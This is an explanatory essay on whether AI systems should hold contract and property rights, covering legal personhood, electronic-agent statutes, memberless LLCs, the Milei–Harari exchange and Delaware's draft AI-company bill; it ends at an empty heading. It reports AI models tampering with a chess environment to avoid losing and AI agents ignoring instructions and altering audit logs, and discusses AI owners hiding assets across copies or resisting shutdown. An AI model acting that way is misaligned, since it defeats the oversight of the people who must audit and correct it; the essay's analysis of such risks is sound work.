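# Contract and Property Rights for AI Systems, and How They Could Shift Economic Control from People to Machines

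## What it means for an AI system to own things and sign contracts

Proposed contract and property rights for AI systems would let an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a company run by one, make binding agreements and hold assets in its own name. Some lawyers and politicians present the change as modest, since companies have long held the same rights. Critics reply that over several decades it could shift wealth, and then political power, away from people. Other writers expect the same rights to make people safer, because an AI system with property would have something to lose. The dispute depends on a few terms from private law that people use loosely in everyday speech.

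### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties. A human who holds legal rights is a natural person. A juristic person is a non-human legal person created by law, and the most familiar example is the company. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists less familiar examples, which are temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador.

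Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when a river has legal personhood, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature can abolish that organisation, and the river will still exist. Similarly, if lawmakers set up a legal person connected with an AI system, the program and the legal person would be two different things.

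Whatever is not a legal person is an object. Cars and dogs are objects, which means that they have owners and cannot be owners.

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights, powers and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. The main ones here are the right to make contracts, the right to own property, the power to sue, the duty to answer when sued, freedom of speech and the vote. A small child can own a house but cannot vote, and can back out of most contracts. A company can own a house and sue the builder, and in some countries it has freedom of speech, but it does not ordinarily vote in public elections. In 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, noted when considering AI that different categories of legal person can have different bundles, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

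So it is better to ask whether AI systems should have economic rights than whether they should be legal persons, which is too broad a question. Economic rights are the rights to make enforceable contracts and to own assets, together with the power to sue, without which a creditor or an owner would depend on other people's goodwill.

### What a contract adds to a promise, and ownership to control

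A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce, unlike a promise to come to dinner. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the American states, distinguishes an "agreement", the bargain that the parties in fact struck, from a "contract", the total legal obligation that results from it. If a customer refuses to pay, the seller can get a court judgment, and officials can then seize the customer's property to satisfy it. This enforcement lets strangers deal with each other at a distance and over long periods. A supplier can ship before the money arrives, and a bank can lend for ten years.

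Anyone who can enforce a contract can also be made to perform one. An AI system can already produce the words of a promise, but no court would hold the system to them or help it collect what it was promised in return.

Ownership differs from control in a similar way. Control is a matter of fact, so an AI system has control of the money in a bank account if it has the password and can move the money. Ownership is a claim that holds against everyone else. The owner can exclude other people from the asset, sell it, pledge it as security for a loan, and keep it for decades. If a thief changes the password, someone who had only control is left with nothing, but the owner still owns the money and can go to court to get it back.

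Lawmakers sometimes tie legal rights to control. Section 16 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers electronic versions of promissory notes, which are written promises to pay that can pass from one holder to another. Someone has "control" of such a note if the record-keeping system reliably identifies them as the party to whom it was issued or transferred. Control gives them the rights that a holder of the paper note would have. But only a "person" can have control, and the Act's definition of that word lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities, but not programs that merely have the access codes.

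### The present rule

AI systems today are property. Alexander and colleagues reviewed the law as of 2025 and found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. They have no rights or duties, cannot hold a copyright, and cannot be held liable for harm. When a self-driving car crashes, American courts look to the driver, the manufacturer and others along the supply chain, much as the victim of a dog bite sues the dog's owner. Legal Futures reported the Law Commission's view that no AI system is yet clearly advanced enough to warrant legal personality, though the option is likely to come up more often as the technology improves.

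A contract needs parties who intend to make it, but software buys and sells with nobody watching. American lawmakers settled this point in the 1990s. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without human review) can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew of it. According to the official comment, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The program is a tool, and its actions bind the person or company that uses it.

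The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress passed a federal counterpart in 2000, codified in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. The federal law protects contracts that electronic agents make only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract binds, so there must always be such a person.

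In their 1999 comment, the drafters assumed that programs work within preset instructions, but they acknowledged that, during the life of the act, AI might lead to programs that learn from experience and rewrite those instructions. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of the new abilities.

A newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, gives the same answer for systems that nobody can fully predict. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic" manner. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated action is attributed. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot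 disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but over one hundred jurisdictions have enacted the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024).

Chesterman concludes that AI systems do not need personhood to take part in commerce. He writes that a slip of the pen binds the author, not the pen. His conclusion is hard to dispute for transactions that someone takes responsibility for. Economic rights would make a difference only where the AI system itself is meant to be a party to the transaction or to keep what it earns.

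### Four arrangements that look the same to a customer

In a hypothetical business started by a woman called Ana, an AI system builds and maintains booking websites for small hotels. A hotel owner visits the site, describes what she needs in a chat window, accepts a price and receives an invoice. These steps could look identical in each of the following arrangements, which differ in whom the contract binds, who owns the proceeds and who can stop the system.

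**The system can be a tool acting for its user.** Ana sets the prices and terms, and the system takes orders within them. The contract is between the hotel and Ana, and the fees belong to her. She can switch the system off at any time, although hotels that have paid for a year of maintenance could then sue her. The electronic-transactions statutes were drafted with this case in mind. The drafters' example was an online bookseller whose machine takes and confirms an order.

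**An agent with delegated spending power.** Ana now gives the system a payment card and $100,000, and tells it to expand the business. It rents servers, buys advertising and hires freelancers without asking her. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a similar instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt points out that this leaves open whether the system may use any platform, how often it must report back, whether it can pass work on to other agents, and who pays if something goes wrong.

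In American law, as Kolt sets out, agency is a relationship between two persons in which one agrees that the other will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software is not a person, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense, despite the name. This matters in practice because a human agent who exceeds his authority may have to pay damages himself, while software has no money of its own to pay them.

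The contracts therefore bind Ana, even when they surprise her. UNCITRAL's model law makes one exception. If the system orders ten thousand servers, the supplier is barred from relying on the order only if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that she did not expect it. Ana owns whatever the system earns, as well as the unspent balance on the card. Chesterman notes that some scholars compare the arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and the master owned. Ana can cancel the card at any time, but the contracts already made remain binding.

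**The manager of a company that people own.** Ana and two partners form a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US company form governed mostly by its own operating agreement. They write into that agreement that the AI system makes the business decisions. This makes it an AI-run company, and the plans for such companies in Delaware and Argentina also build on the company form. The hotel's contract now binds the LLC, which is a juristic person. The LLC owns the fees and owes the server bill. Its owners, known as members, have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they put in. They are also the residual claimants, which means they get whatever is left after the company pays its debts.

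The AI system has no rights in this arrangement, however many decisions it makes. The members can amend the agreement, replace the system or wind up the company, and a court can dissolve it. But members who collect their share every quarter and never look at the system's decisions may not realize in time that they need to step in.

**An AI owner.** Here the AI system holds assets for itself, and no human is entitled to them. It might hold them directly, if a legislature allowed that, or through a juristic person that exists only for its benefit. The hotel's contract binds the AI owner, so a hotel with a complaint would sue it and collect from its assets. The fees also belong to the AI owner, and profits accumulate because no human has a residual claim on them. Ana cannot withdraw the money or direct the business, though she might be a creditor if she lent it the first $100,000.

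Stopping an AI owner would fall to courts, to creditors with unpaid judgments, to suppliers whose contracts let them end the service, or to a legislature that withdraws the status. However, the right to own money would not give an AI the right to keep running. If Ana still owns the computers and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system), she could lawfully switch it off and still have no claim to its bank balance. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) describes this kind of dependence in AI companions, where the corporation supplies the model, controls access to it and can alter or end it. But with property rights and enough money, an AI could try to buy its weights and hardware, or rent computers from someone who wants to keep it as a customer.

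### Why consciousness is a separate question

Companies hold economic rights even though nobody thinks they feel anything. Chesterman distinguishes inherent reasons for granting personhood, which are based on the moral worth of the being, from instrumental reasons, which are based on convenience. For example, it is easier to deal with one company than with ten thousand shareholders. In practice, companies have legal personhood for instrumental reasons, and much of the case for economic rights for AI systems is instrumental too.

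The law can protect a being's welfare without making it a legal person. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, which can suffer, but Alexander and colleagues observe that those laws still class animals as objects. Whether AI systems can experience anything is unresolved, as Cheong writes, and if one could, the law would have to consider its interests in continued existence, freedom from suffering and protection against forced modification. None of these is an economic right, so a legislature could protect a conscious AI system from cruelty without letting it own property.

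An AI system does not need to be conscious to have economic rights. But if a state recognised an AI system as a being with rights like a human's, it would probably find it hard to deny the system the right to own property.

The two grounds also differ in how secure the rights are. Courts can dissolve a company, or disregard its separate personality and hold the people behind it liable. A state has no comparable freedom to remove a human being's fundamental rights. Alexander and colleagues therefore warn against treating company-style personhood as a first step towards the human kind, since the law has no way to convert one into the other. They tentatively favour the human kind for some future, very human-like systems because it would make the law as a whole more coherent, an argument they do not base on sentience. Chesterman is more reserved, writing that most legal systems could give AI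 systems some form of personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

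## Why the comparison with companies makes these rights look harmless

The usual case for giving AI systems economic rights compares them to companies. As Boyle (2024) notes in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, legal systems already recognize corporations as artificial persons. This comparison matters in practice because lawyers argue by analogy. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, expects that lawyers could build a plausible case for AI personhood on existing law about either business corporations or intelligent animals. Animals cannot own anything, so anyone who wants AI systems to hold assets will use the comparison with corporations.

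### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies are not human beings.
2. Companies can nevertheless own assets, make contracts and sue.
3. Society has gained from these rights and has kept companies under control.
4. AI systems resemble companies in the respects that matter for safety.
5. Therefore, AI systems could safely hold the same rights.

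Companies hold contract and property rights without being human, so the objection that AI systems cannot have rights because they are not human fails, though some American state legislators rely on it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, uses legislative history and conversations with state representatives to explain why some states treat embryos as legal persons but deny AI systems that status. The legislators' test turned out to be human genetics, which cannot explain why corporations are legal persons.

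A more serious worry is that an AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the people affected oppose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reply that the law already gives economic rights to "intelligent, misaligned, and goal-seeking non-human agents", meaning corporations. A tobacco company, for example, seeks profit from a product that the health ministry wants people to give up. The government taxes the company and restricts its advertising, and injured smokers sue it, but nobody proposes to take away its right to hold a bank account. If conflicting goals were a reason to deny economic rights, most companies would have to lose theirs.

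Salib and Goldstein go further and treat nearly every sale as a deal between misaligned parties. A seller who has been paid would gain most by keeping the goods too. The threat of a lawsuit makes delivery the better choice, even though the seller's goals have not changed. On this view, contract law exists for parties whose goals conflict, so conflicting goals are a reason to extend it to AI systems.

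One proposal would give AI systems contract, property and tort rights. Contract rights are nearly worthless to an AI system if anyone may take what it earns, so it also needs property rights. It needs tort rights, which let a victim sue over a wrongful injury, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy the system unless it accepted their terms. Companies already hold all three, so a legislature would be copying a familiar set of rights.

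Salib and Goldstein's main argument concerns the incentives for peaceful trade that would face artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. They do not claim that resembling companies is enough to make the rights safe, and they write that the rights are no panacea. The comparison with companies shows that a legal person can have its own goals and still be tolerable. Showing that AI systems would be safe as legal persons also requires the claims about control and resemblance.

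### How companies became persons

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) notes that the idea of a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, who used it in a 1250 commentary on Church law to describe how a monastery could hold certain rights. The idea was useful because a monastery goes on owning land after its monks die. But Innocent also stressed that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from a human's.

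The Dutch East India Company received legal personhood in 1602, becoming the first modern company to do so, according to Brakel (2026) in *Should AIs be people too?*. It could own property, make contracts and go to court as a single entity, whereas earlier merchants had acted as a collection of individuals. Many other countries copied the arrangement. In the nineteenth century, English and American lawyers developed corporate personhood further to deal with firms that had grown very large. A Verso Books essay traces today's newer kinds of legal person back to the nineteenth-century version.

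Legal theorists disagreed about what a company was. Some thought it was a fiction, and others thought it was a real group with a will of its own. The American philosopher John Dewey tried to end the argument in a 1926 article, *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, which Salib and Goldstein cite. He argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, so lawyers do not need a theory of a company's inner nature. Forrest, a former judge, takes a similar position in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, where she describes legal personhood as a flexible and political concept that has changed throughout American history.

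If Dewey is right, nothing in the nature of machines stops a legislature from making them legal persons, but the legal personhood of companies does not oblige it to do so. Lawmakers would have to consider the effects of the change, and the history of companies can help predict them only if AI systems would operate under similar conditions.

### Harari and Milei on Amsterdam and Batavia

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, drew on that history in a Financial Times article written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. He proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate. He compared it to the limited liability company, whose invention he credited to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026), he hoped Buenos Aires would be for AI what Amsterdam had been in the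 age of sail. Futurism quotes him as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the government's bill keeps a human answerable for the company's debts.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. He agreed that such companies might create enormous wealth, but he feared that personhood would open the financial, economic and political systems to them all at once. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) printed long extracts in Spanish, in which Harari argues that human chief executives want their company to succeed and fear its bankruptcy, but as living beings they care even more about their own freedom and fear prison. An AI chief executive would have only the corporate motives, and Harari expects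 that it would do almost anything to avoid bankruptcy.

He also cited experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. According to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of the article, AI models that were losing to a powerful chess engine tampered with the game environment. The experiments are weak evidence about companies, since a chess game has no creditors or courts, but they do show that some models will look for a way around the rules when they cannot win by following them.

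Harari then cited the Dutch East India Company, which in 1619 captured the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, burned it down and built the city of Batavia in its place. The company ruled an empire from there for the benefit of its shareholders, which is why historians call it a "company-state". Harari warned that Argentina might end up with an "AI-state", whose people would live under non-human corporations, and that Buenos Aires could become a new Batavia.

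Milei published a long reply later that month. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that he accepted that nobody can imprison an AI system, but pointed out that nobody can imprison a company either. Courts fine companies, seize their assets and dissolve them, and he argued that the same penalties could deter an AI agent that values its own survival or resources. He added that people also exploit loopholes, and governments do not abolish corporations because of it. He also argued that autonomous AI organisations might appear whether or not the law recognises them, and that officials could more easily monitor and dissolve those with legal personhood.

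Milei is probably right that a registered company is easier to find and sue than a program with no legal identity. But his argument about deterrence assumes, as Harari's does, that an AI-run company would try hard to survive. Milei concludes that it would obey the law, and Harari that it would break the law if survival required it. A human executive faced with the same choice can let the company fail, because the executive's own survival does not depend on it.

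The story of Batavia also casts doubt on the claim that society kept control. The Dutch state kept control of its company in the end, taking over the company's possessions when the business collapsed in the late eighteenth century, but for the people of Java this only changed who ruled them. So a company can answer to the government that created it while the people under its power have no say.

Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, agrees that corporate rights are the best analogy to rights for robots, but he counts this against robot rights. He thinks the most important effect of corporate rights has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters by giving capital too much influence over politics and law. That judgement is severe, since the same rights let thousands of strangers pool their savings to build a railway. Brakel, who is more moderate,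 calls corporate personhood a pragmatic innovation that took centuries to refine and constrain. Much of people's control over companies therefore came from later laws on matters such as labour, competition and accounting. A legislature that gave AI systems the rights companies first had would still have to work out the later restraints.

### Who receives the profits and who owes the duties

The premise that AI systems resemble companies has more serious problems. According to a separate article from the Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk think tank for which Brakel also writes, we can tell ourselves that humans are "pulling the levers" in a corporation. The newsletter Future of Citizenship similarly describes legal personality as a fiction that the law grants to corporations because people run them.

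People collect a company's profits as its residual claimants. One company may own another, but the chain of ownership normally ends with human beings such as founders, savers or pensioners. They become richer when the company does, so they have a reason to watch its managers and replace bad ones. An AI that owns property has no people who profit from its wealth and supervise it for that reason.

The best reply is that the law already allows legal persons without owners. A foundation holds assets for a purpose set out in its charter. The Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark, for example, has no shareholders but controls one of the world's largest brewers. Some trusts also serve a purpose rather than individual beneficiaries. Ownerless wealth can be large and last for generations without doing obvious harm.

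People sit on the Carlsberg Foundation's board, its money pays for scientific research, and public authorities supervise it. If an AI system managed a similar foundation, its money would still go to human purposes. An AI owner, however, could spend its wealth on goals that no person shares, or keep reinvesting it. The lack of a residual claimant, a person entitled to what remains after all obligations are met, is therefore a real difference between an AI owner and an ordinary company, though it does not arise when an AI runs a company that people own.

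The people who direct a company also owe it fiduciary duties, which require them to act carefully and put its interests ahead of their own. If a director secretly diverts a valuable contract to a firm she owns, a court can order her to hand over the profit. Software has no money to hand over, and it may have no private interests to put aside.

Lawmakers and investors could fill the gap left by an AI manager's lack of fiduciary duties, provided the owners can claim against a person or an insurer if the AI betrays them. Delaware already lets the members of an LLC remove fiduciary duties in the operating agreement, apart from a basic duty of good faith and fair dealing, and investors still put money into such companies. Developers can also test an AI manager on thousands of simulated temptations before anyone hires it, which nobody can do with a human director. Testing may well reduce the number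 of betrayals, but it does not give the owners anyone to claim from after one happens.

### Decisions at human speed

Brakel argues that the Dutch East India Company could act only as fast as its human officers, and that every corporate decision can be traced to an identifiable director. An AI agent, however, can take important actions that no person specifically authorised.

Both halves of this contrast are oversimplified. AI and other algorithms already make most buying and selling decisions, according to The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026). A trading firm can buy and sell within fractions of a second without a director approving each trade. In a large company, a decision may pass through so many committees that nobody can say who made it. If an AI system kept complete records, its decisions might be easier to trace than people's. Hoel and Aguirre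 recommend that AI decisions be readable by humans in court.

The difference is greater for decisions that change a company's structure. Shareholders usually meet once a year, accountants report every few months, and lawsuits take longer. These checks work fairly well because people also need weeks of meetings and signatures to complete a merger or sell a whole business. If AI systems managed both the buyer and the seller, they could agree on a deal and move the assets in an afternoon, before any creditor heard about it.

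AI systems can transact faster than companies, but lawmakers could require a delay before such transactions, as many already do for large mergers. This would work only if the delay covered the important transactions and someone used the time to review them.

### Which copy owes the money

A company is one entity with one entry in a public register, whereas anyone who has an AI system's weights and enough computers can run many copies of it. Brakel writes that thousands or millions of near-identical versions could appear overnight. Hoel and Aguirre describe frontier AI systems as "swarm-like", which in their view makes it harder to treat one as a single person.

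Debt shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose Ana's system for building hotel websites becomes an AI owner, borrows $1 million and runs as a thousand copies. One copy negotiated the loan, another can move the money, and a third has promised a hotel a refund. When the loan falls due, the bank has to know whom to sue.

A court could decide that the weights are the legal person. All thousand copies would then be one owner and one debtor, which would suit the bank. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If Ana's system used such a model, a stranger could run the same legal person on a rented computer, and that copy could take on debts for it or claim its money.

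Alternatively, the law could treat each running copy as a separate person. The copy that negotiated the loan would owe the $1 million, but it might own nothing, or might have stopped running months ago. A system could also deliberately leave its debts with one copy and its assets with another, then shut the first copy down. Human debtors sometimes hide assets with relatives, but an AI system could create a new copy to hold its assets in a few seconds.

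The third possibility, and the best reply to the whole problem, is a register. An official would record one entity under one number, and that entity would own the money and owe the debts. Cryptographic keys, which work like passwords that are hard to forge, could show which copies may sign for it. A copy without a key would have no more authority than a stranger who claims to work for a company. Hoel and Aguirre themselves recommend registering AI systems, as part of their plan to stop people from using them as a shield against liability.

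A register would also deal with upgrades. A company remains the same debtor after replacing every director and employee, and a registered entity could remain the same debtor after moving to a newer model. But the legal person would then be the registered entity, and the AI system would be its manager. The comparison with companies therefore works only once the AI system is no longer the owner and has a role much like a director's.

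Copies of an AI model tend to have the same aims, with or without a register. A thousand companies with separate names and creditors that all run on one model may make the same choices at the same moment without communicating. Officials who trace the ownership of a thousand shell companies set up by one person will eventually find that person, but a thousand AI owners might have no common owner to find. Lawmakers could make each company record which model runs it, which would reveal the connection but would not make the companies independent of each other. The comparison therefore fails here even with a good register.

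### Companies with nobody in them

Hoel and Aguirre's main legal objection is to machine-only corporations. They argue that almost any rights for AI systems, including those that come with running such a corporation, would lead step by step to a "rights monster" that disempowers people. Hoel (2026) explains in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that companies have gained many rights similar to a person's over several centuries, including, in the United States, the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that runs a company would immediately inherit them all, even if the legislature had meant only to make contracts and ownership easier.

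"Inherit" is slightly inaccurate legally, because the company holds the rights and its manager only exercises them, as with Ana's LLC. But if nobody can overrule an AI manager, the AI system has the practical benefit of the company's rights.

Hoel expects that some AI systems would use their first rights to press for more, until they had nearly the full status of a human being, because people see human qualities in an AI system far more readily than in a company and an AI system can argue for its own rights. The history of companies gives this prediction mixed support. Companies did win rights to political speech, with human lawyers arguing for them, but after several centuries they still do not ordinarily vote. Alexander and colleagues also found that the law has no way to convert a company's legal personality into that of a human being.

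Hoel also claims more generally that rights for AI systems inherently mean a loss of control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue instead that under American law, even an AI system with a human being's fundamental rights could be subject to a mandatory off-switch, since courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others. In their view, a reversible suspension, which stores the system's weights and state, would pass that test in almost every situation relevant to safety, although permanent deletion might not. If they are right, Hoel's general claim is too strong. But a suspended AI system would still own its assets, and somebody would have to notice the danger before switching it off.

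The law already allows each human role to be missing from some kind of entity. Foundations have no owners, some LLCs have no fiduciary duties, and trading firms leave thousands of decisions to programs. In all of these, people still fill the remaining roles and can step in when something goes wrong. A corporation with no human owner, director or employee would leave every role empty at once. The long experience with companies is poor evidence that this would be safe, because those companies had people in them.

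Hoel and Aguirre therefore recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. Hoel does not object to human organisations that include AI, so a company could still let an AI system do most of its work. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies partly meets their recommendation. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), it requires a member who supplies the capital, but the AI system would manage the business autonomously. The member could be another company, and there might be several companies between the AI system and the nearest human.

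## Legal routes by which an AI system could come to hold assets

Lawyers and legislators have worked out four main routes by which an AI system could hold assets or run a company that holds them. A founder could leave an ordinary LLC with no members and an algorithm in charge. A legislature could make AI systems legal persons outright, an idea the European Parliament once wanted studied. Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies run by AI systems. The routes differ most in who, if anyone, is entitled to the profits.

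### The LLC without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in a 2014 article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that existing company law already lets software control property without a human owner. To do this with her hotel-website business, Ana would register an LLC with herself as the only member, adopt an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever the AI system decides, and then resign as a member. The LLC would keep its bank account and contracts, and the agreement would still bind it to follow the system's decisions. The system would remain an object in law and the LLC would be the owner, but no human inside the company could overrule the system.

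Bayern relied on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model statute that a number of states have adopted. Under the act, the operating agreement governs the company's activities, and a member can leave at any time. The obstacle is section 701, which dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. However, section 110 lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them, so Bayern reads it as a default that Ana could cancel in the agreement before she resigned.

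Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, doubt that a court would accept this. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be strange for one to govern a company with no members. Legislators who allowed 90 days without a member also probably expected somebody to find a new one. Delaware's LLC statute is less helpful to Bayern, because a memberless company survives there only if a successor takes over within 90 days or another period the agreement sets. A judge would have to decide whether an agreement could set a period as long as five hundred years.

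Bayern's fallback is to set up two LLCs that are each the other's only member, so that both always have a member but neither has a human one. He replied to his critics in 2019 that judges usually apply company statutes as written, even when the results are unfamiliar. His reading of the uniform act is plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on such a company, and a founder who relied on his reading would risk having the business wound up.

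Under the uniform act, a member who leaves an LLC keeps her economic interest, so Ana would lose her vote but still receive her share of any profits the company paid out. The system might never pay any out, and she could not make it do so. The LLC would become an AI owner in the full sense only after she also gave up this interest, for example by transferring it to the company.

Stopping the company could also be difficult. The act lets a court dissolve an LLC whose activities are unlawful, but only if a member applies, so no one could apply if the company had no members. The state could still dissolve the company for failing to file its reports or pay its fees, but a competent AI system would presumably file and pay on time.

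Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He claimed that an algorithm can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, so the weaknesses of the memberless LLC matter less. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration if one government becomes stricter. He expected criminals to benefit first, since an algorithm cannot go to prison. LoPucki was concerned with control rather than ownership, and such a company could have human shareholders on paper who never intervene.

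Daniel Gervais and John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, published the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* in Science in 2023. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, recall the essay's claim that several states have no clear legal bar to an AI agent running a company without a human in charge. They conclude that a ban would probably fail and that lawmakers should give autonomous systems a legal form, so that a victim has somebody to sue. LoPucki read the law in much the same way but saw a danger that lawmakers should prevent.

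### Electronic personhood in Europe

A legislature could avoid these arguments about LLC statutes by granting AI systems legal personality directly. The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, which voted in February 2017 by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

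The Parliament had asked for a study, mainly out of interest in liability, though news reports often described this as granting rights to robots. But an electronic person that must pay damages needs money to pay them, so the proposal would in practice have required robots, or funds in their name, to hold assets. The resolution left open who would receive any remaining money.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that the company was a poor model for a robot's legal status, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. The Commission published its AI strategy the same month and did not take up electronic personhood. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, since the law could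 attribute harm from AI systems to existing persons, and warned that a new legal person without funds would give victims nothing. The Parliament itself wrote in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's 2024 AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is more concrete and keeps an owner. The state created an AI Commission in 2024, and one of its subcommittees spent the following year studying how companies might use AI agents. The resulting 36-page draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

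An AIC would have one member and one manager. The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions towards predetermined goals without routine human supervision. The member can be an individual or a Delaware company or trust, but only entities can apply for the trial period, so no individual could own an AIC directly during it.

The member can take profits out while the company is running, as long as enough capital remains, and receives whatever is left after the company closes and pays its debts. It can also close the company at any time and change the agent's training and abilities. Because the member has these powers of an owner, the AIC is a company that an AI runs but does not own.

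Under the draft, the company owns the assets, and only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. The agent counts as a "person" in its role as manager, and the operating agreement binds it, but only the company and the member may enforce that agreement in court. Press accounts have sometimes blurred who holds these rights. WHYY's *Not putting brakes on*, for instance, describes an agent that would be able to own assets and file lawsuits.

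The draft also rules out Bayern's arrangement for AICs. An AIC with no member dissolves, whatever its operating agreement says. One AIC cannot be a member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask a court to dissolve an AIC, so someone can apply even when the company has no member to do so.

One remaining gap is that no provision requires the chain of owners above the AIC to end with a human. If courts accepted memberless LLCs, a memberless Delaware LLC could in principle become the member of an AIC and collect its profits. The state committee that admits applicants could refuse it, but the law would not require the committee to do so.

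#### Capital and limited liability

In return for limited liability, the member must keep the AIC adequately capitalized. The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. It must hold at least that amount in cash or close equivalents. If the company falls short, the member must pay in more, and creditors can enforce this duty. The draft does not specify the minimum, and whether any minimum would cover a serious accident is a broader question about liability.

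The member loses protection in a few cases. If the AIC is undercapitalized, someone with a claim against it can try to show that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent. The draft blocks that argument when the AIC has enough capital, but the member is still liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention every exception but the last, which may prove important because an agent that pursued a profitable new line of business would put the member at risk.

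The drafters also had to decide what it means for a company with no human workers to know or intend something. They presume that the company knows any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intends whatever it does and the consequences a prudent person would foresee. Fasken is unsure how this would work in practice. A large language model could derive an enormous number of facts from its training, and a court would have to decide how many of them count as the company's knowledge.

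#### The log

The AI manager must document each of its actions in a signed record. The owner must keep these records for at least two years after the trial, and state officials can inspect them. The AI manager therefore writes much of the evidence that officials will use to judge it. Fasken reports an objection based on recent security incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and manipulated records and audit logs. If an agent can alter its log, the log may not show inspectors what the agent actually did.

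Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that such incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware proposes a regulatory one. He compared the technical sandbox to a firewall and the regulatory one to a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. However, an inspector of an AIC would depend heavily on the log, whereas a fire inspector can look at the building.

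State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, says that an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Fasken describes a further safeguard, in which the agent would check each planned action against limits encoded in its software. Neither requirement is in the June draft. Even if an attorney reviewed the logs, they might not notice a false one if its entries were consistent with each other. Bank statements and customers' own copies of contracts would be harder for the agent to change. The log would also be more reliable if it were kept by a separate system that the agent could not write to. The committee could require such a system for admission, but the draft does not oblige it to.

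#### The 30-month trial

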